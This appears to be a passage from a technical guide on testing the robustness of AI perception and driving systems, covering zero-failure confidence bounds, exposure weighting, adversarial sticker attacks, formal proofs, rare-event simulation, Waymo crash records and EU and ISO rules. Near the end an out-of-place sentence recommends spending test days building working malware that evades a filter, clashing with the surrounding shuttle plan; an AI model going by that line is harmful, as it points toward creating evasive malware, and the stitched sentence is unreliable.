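Zhang and colleagues drew 100 random changes per picture. That is enough to estimate the average PR over thousands of pictures, but not to establish a PR of 99% for any single picture, because a model that passes all 100 tests could still fail on up to 3% of such changes. Their distributions are all forms of pixel noise, but a tester can apply the same definition to fog by drawing visibility values from sensor readings taken where the system will work.

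### How many runs are enough

Suppose a system fails in a share p of runs, independently each time. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system completes ten independent test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate per run is 1 − 0.05^0.1, or about 26%. If the true rate were higher, ten runs without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

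| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

When no failures occur in 30 or more runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. The stop-sign simulation had ten runs per setting, so a setting without a violation is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

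A test can continue after a failure, but supporting the same claim then takes more runs. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes 473 runs if one fails and 628 if two do. The tester has to fix the number of runs and allowed failures beforehand, because someone who keeps adding runs until the figures look good will eventually get a pass by luck.

A system that meets the requirement can also fail a test of this kind. If it fails in 0.5% of runs, it meets a 1% requirement but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. Developers should therefore aim for a failure rate well below the one they have to prove, or plan a longer test that allows some failures.

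The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and represent the conditions in the claim, so it doesn't apply to 300 drives through one patch of fog or to the 25 pairwise tests in the stop-sign plan. If engineers change the software after a failure, the count starts again, and the runs that revealed the fault cannot be used as new evidence that the repair worked.

A claim that meets these conditions might read: "In 299 approaches to stop signs, drawn at random from foggy mornings at 40 junctions last winter, software version 7 never crossed the line. With 95% confidence, it fails in less than 1% of such approaches." This claim is much narrower than "the car is safe in fog", but another tester could check it.

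### Weighting by exposure

Conditions differ in how often a system meets them. To get an overall failure rate, the tester multiplies the rate in each condition by the share of use in that condition and adds up the results. Suppose a car meets fog in 2% of its hours and fails in 5% of foggy runs, while it fails in 0.01% of clear ones. With equally many runs per hour in both conditions, the overall rate is

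0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.01% = 0.1% + 0.0098% ≈ 0.11%

Fog causes about nine tenths of the failures. Halving the failure rate in fog would reduce the overall rate to 0.06%, whereas eliminating every failure in clear weather would reduce it only to 0.10%.

The weights apply only to a particular place and season. If the operator moves the same car and software to a coast that is foggy 10% of the time, the overall failure rate rises to about 0.51%. A report should therefore give the rate for each condition as well as the overall rate, so that a new operator can apply different weights. The overall rate can also hide a condition in which the car should not drive. A 5% failure rate in fog may be a reason to keep the car off the road on foggy days, however low the overall rate is.

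Exposure also affects how to divide the runs. If a tester draws 300 runs in proportion to use, about six will be in fog, which is far too few to measure the condition that causes most of the failures. It is better to test fog separately, with many more runs than its share of use, and weight the results by exposure afterwards.

Weighting failures by how often their conditions occurred in the past is unsafe when someone might attack the system. Suppose that a pattern of stickers appears by chance on one sign in a million and makes the car miss the sign 80% of the time. Weighted by exposure, the pattern adds less than 0.0001% to the failure rate, and a tester would reasonably ignore it. But an attacker who discovers the pattern can put it on every sign in a district, raising the failure rate there to 80%. An attacker can also wait for fog, when the system is already weak. The correct weight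 then depends on what the attacker knows and wants, which testers can't learn from last year's records.

Testers should therefore report attacks separately, stating how often an attempted attack succeeds and how much access and effort it requires. If a manager needs a combined figure for a budget, testers should give a range, from the figure assuming no attacks to the figure assuming an attack at every opportunity.

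### What a proof can cover

A proof about a model needs an exact description of the allowed changes. Small pixel changes can be described exactly, and so can fog simulated with the fog equation. In principle, one could prove that a model labels a given photograph correctly at every simulated visibility from 50 metres to 10 kilometres. That would be a stronger result than a test at a hundred visibilities, because the model's label could change between two tested values. But the proof would apply only to fog that matches the equation.

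No such formula describes the set of images that mud and stickers can produce. A prover can instead use a larger set that does have a formula, such as every possible content of a rectangle covering 5% of the picture. A proof for that set covers every sticker that fits inside the rectangle, but it also covers many patterns that no printer or camera could produce. A model may fail the requirement because of those impossible patterns alone.

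*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022), a master's thesis, explains why the usual certification methods are difficult to transfer to learned systems. In conventional software, engineers can check intermediate values that have a meaning, such as a distance or a speed. A neural network has millions of intermediate numbers without individual meanings, so engineers have little to compare with the known laws of the problem and far too many combinations to enumerate. Provers have made progress with networks since then, but the more basic obstacle for realistic changes is that nobody has written down everything that can happen to a road sign.

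Proofs are more practical for the simple programs around a model than for the model itself. An engineer may be able to prove that a controller never opens a gate without a match from the face-recognition model, even though nobody can prove that the match is right.

### Estimating rare failures

Showing by plain sampling that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. Rare-event methods need fewer runs because they steer a simulation towards failures and account for how unlikely those failures are. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 estimator by Webb and colleagues for models that seldom fail, and later, more efficient estimators that use the model's gradients.

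One such method, called splitting, works in stages. Suppose the failure is hitting a pedestrian, and the simulator records the smallest gap between car and pedestrian in each run. The tester makes 1,000 random runs, keeps the 100 with the smallest gaps, and varies those runs to make 1,000 new ones that are at least as close. The tester chooses the variations so that the new runs still occur in their natural proportions. If a tenth of the runs pass each of six thresholds, and the sixth is a collision, the estimated chance is

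0.1⁶ = 0.000001

or one in a million, from about 6,000 runs.

The method relies on a measure of how close a run came to failure, so it can miss failures that give no warning. A car that brakes for a T-shirt with a stop sign on it may have had an ample gap a moment before. Any fault in the simulator or in the assumed distribution of conditions also affects the estimate. If the simulator draws one pedestrian in a thousand wrongly, an estimate of one collision in a million may be far from the truth. The method hardly works on a test track, where nobody can restart a drive from the moment before a near miss and vary it slightly.

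### Records from the road

Field records need no assumed weights, because the system encounters each condition as often as it occurs in actual use. Waymo has published the largest such analysis for driverless cars, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
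| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo took their crashes from police records, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It also adjusted the injury figures for the estimated 32% of crashes that people never report. The group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers because no one knows how many miles attentive people drive. The analysis therefore shows that the cars crash less than current drivers, but not whether they match a careful driver. Waymo could not adjust for the time of day, and neither group drove in much snow.

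The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation, independently reached a similar conclusion. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers counted only the 64 crashes that they judged an ordinary person would have reported to the police. The crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. For crashes with injuries it was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The results varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

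Small counts need the same care as in a planned test. Waymo lists 100% fewer serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had none in either city. In Los Angeles, zero crashes in 67.1 million miles gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, zero in 8.6 million miles gives a limit of 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta figure alone does not establish that the cars are safer there. For deaths, Waymo considers even its total mileage too small for a conclusion. If people had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would need about 300 million miles without one to show that it did better.

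The records also omit some of the failures that matter most for this kind of testing. Waymo's figures cover only surface streets, while the closed lanes that led to its recalls were on freeways. Entering a construction zone without hitting anything also does not count as a crash. The analysis pools all past software versions, so a fault in the newest one would barely affect the average. It also measures the cars together with Waymo's remote staff, who can give a car extra information in unusual situations. Although a good record is strong evidence about the conditions that produced it, it provides almost no evidence about an attack that nobody has tried yet.

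Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Waymo does not use the crash rates for this decision. An operator with a new system must also rely on a safety case, because there are no field records until the system has run unattended.

### What the rules ask for

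Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires systems classified as high-risk to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lives. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 covers attacks, including adversarial examples, which developers must address where appropriate. This division broadly matches the one between failure rates and searches. Developers must state accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but Article 15 sets no perturbation budget, failure rate or number of runs. It leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, aims to help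 with that work by connecting the legal terms to machine-learning research.

Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed it, and that amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) gives two new dates:

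- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

Systems already on the market by then need to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Driverless cars are largely outside this timetable. Article 15 does not apply directly to the products listed in Section B of Annex I, because the EU regulates them through their own safety laws. Cars are on that list, and the amendment added machinery. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

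A more specific document for carmakers is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), which covers AI in safety-related systems of mass-produced vehicles other than mopeds. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard, and it has been due for revision since February 2026. It describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue for the "absence of unreasonable risk", and it covers unsafe behaviour of the whole vehicle as well as wrong outputs from a model. It complements ISO 21448 by dealing specifically with machine learning.

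The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in any product. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical assessment methods. Part 2, from 2023, gives a methodology for using formal methods. These documents help a tester choose and describe a method, but the operator or the regulator still has to set the acceptable failure rate.

### Choosing tests on a fixed budget

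| Test | Cost | Repeatability | Coverage | Realism | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | High, and may need a special model | Exact | Every change in a set with a formula | Low | No failure in the set, for the inputs examined |
| Search within a small budget | Low | Exact, with the same settings | Slight changes to any pixel | Low | This search found none |
| Random filters or simulated weather | Low | Exact | Effects that somebody programmed | Low to medium | Failure rate under the simulated changes |
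| Search with realistic attacks | Medium to high | Medium | Whatever the searchers think of | High | This search found none |
| Closed-loop simulation | Medium, once built | High | Many combinations and long sequences | Medium | System failure rate in the simulator |
| Track or road test | High | Low | Few conditions | High | System failure rate, down to about 1% |
| Field records | Very high, and only after launch | None | Whatever has happened so far | Complete | Past failure rate of past versions |

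No row scores well in every column, so a test plan has to combine several. Suppose a team has 100 working days to test a driverless shuttle before its first unattended service. The team already has a simulator and can make 15 careful runs a day on a track. It might divide the days as follows.

| Work | Days | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Small-perturbation search on the perception model | 5 | Reject weak models early |
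| Scenario list, validity checks and comparison of simulated with real pictures | 10 | Decide which simulated results to trust |
| 30,000 random runs in simulation | 30 | Show a failure rate below 0.01% in the simulator |
| Search for realistic attacks, in simulation and with printed objects | 25 | Find attacks, or record how much effort found none |
| 300 runs on the track | 20 | Show a failure rate below 1% in one stated mix of conditions |
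| Reserve for repeats after a repair | 10 | Retest the repaired version |

If the team spreads the 300 track runs evenly over five conditions, it gets 60 in each, and the limit for any single condition rises to about 5%. The team may do better to use most of the runs on the one or two conditions that contribute most to the weighted failure rate, such as fog, and rely on the simulator for the other conditions.

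A malware filter can't be tested on a track, and attackers matter far more than weather, so most of the 50 days for simulation and driving should instead go to building working malware that evades the filter.

The reserve is easy to cut, but the team will need it if the shuttle fails on the track. If the engineers then change the software, the earlier runs no longer count towards the new version. Ten days allow 150 more runs, enough to show a failure rate below 2%. A team that must prove 1% should therefore do some of its track runs early, while there is still time to restart the count.
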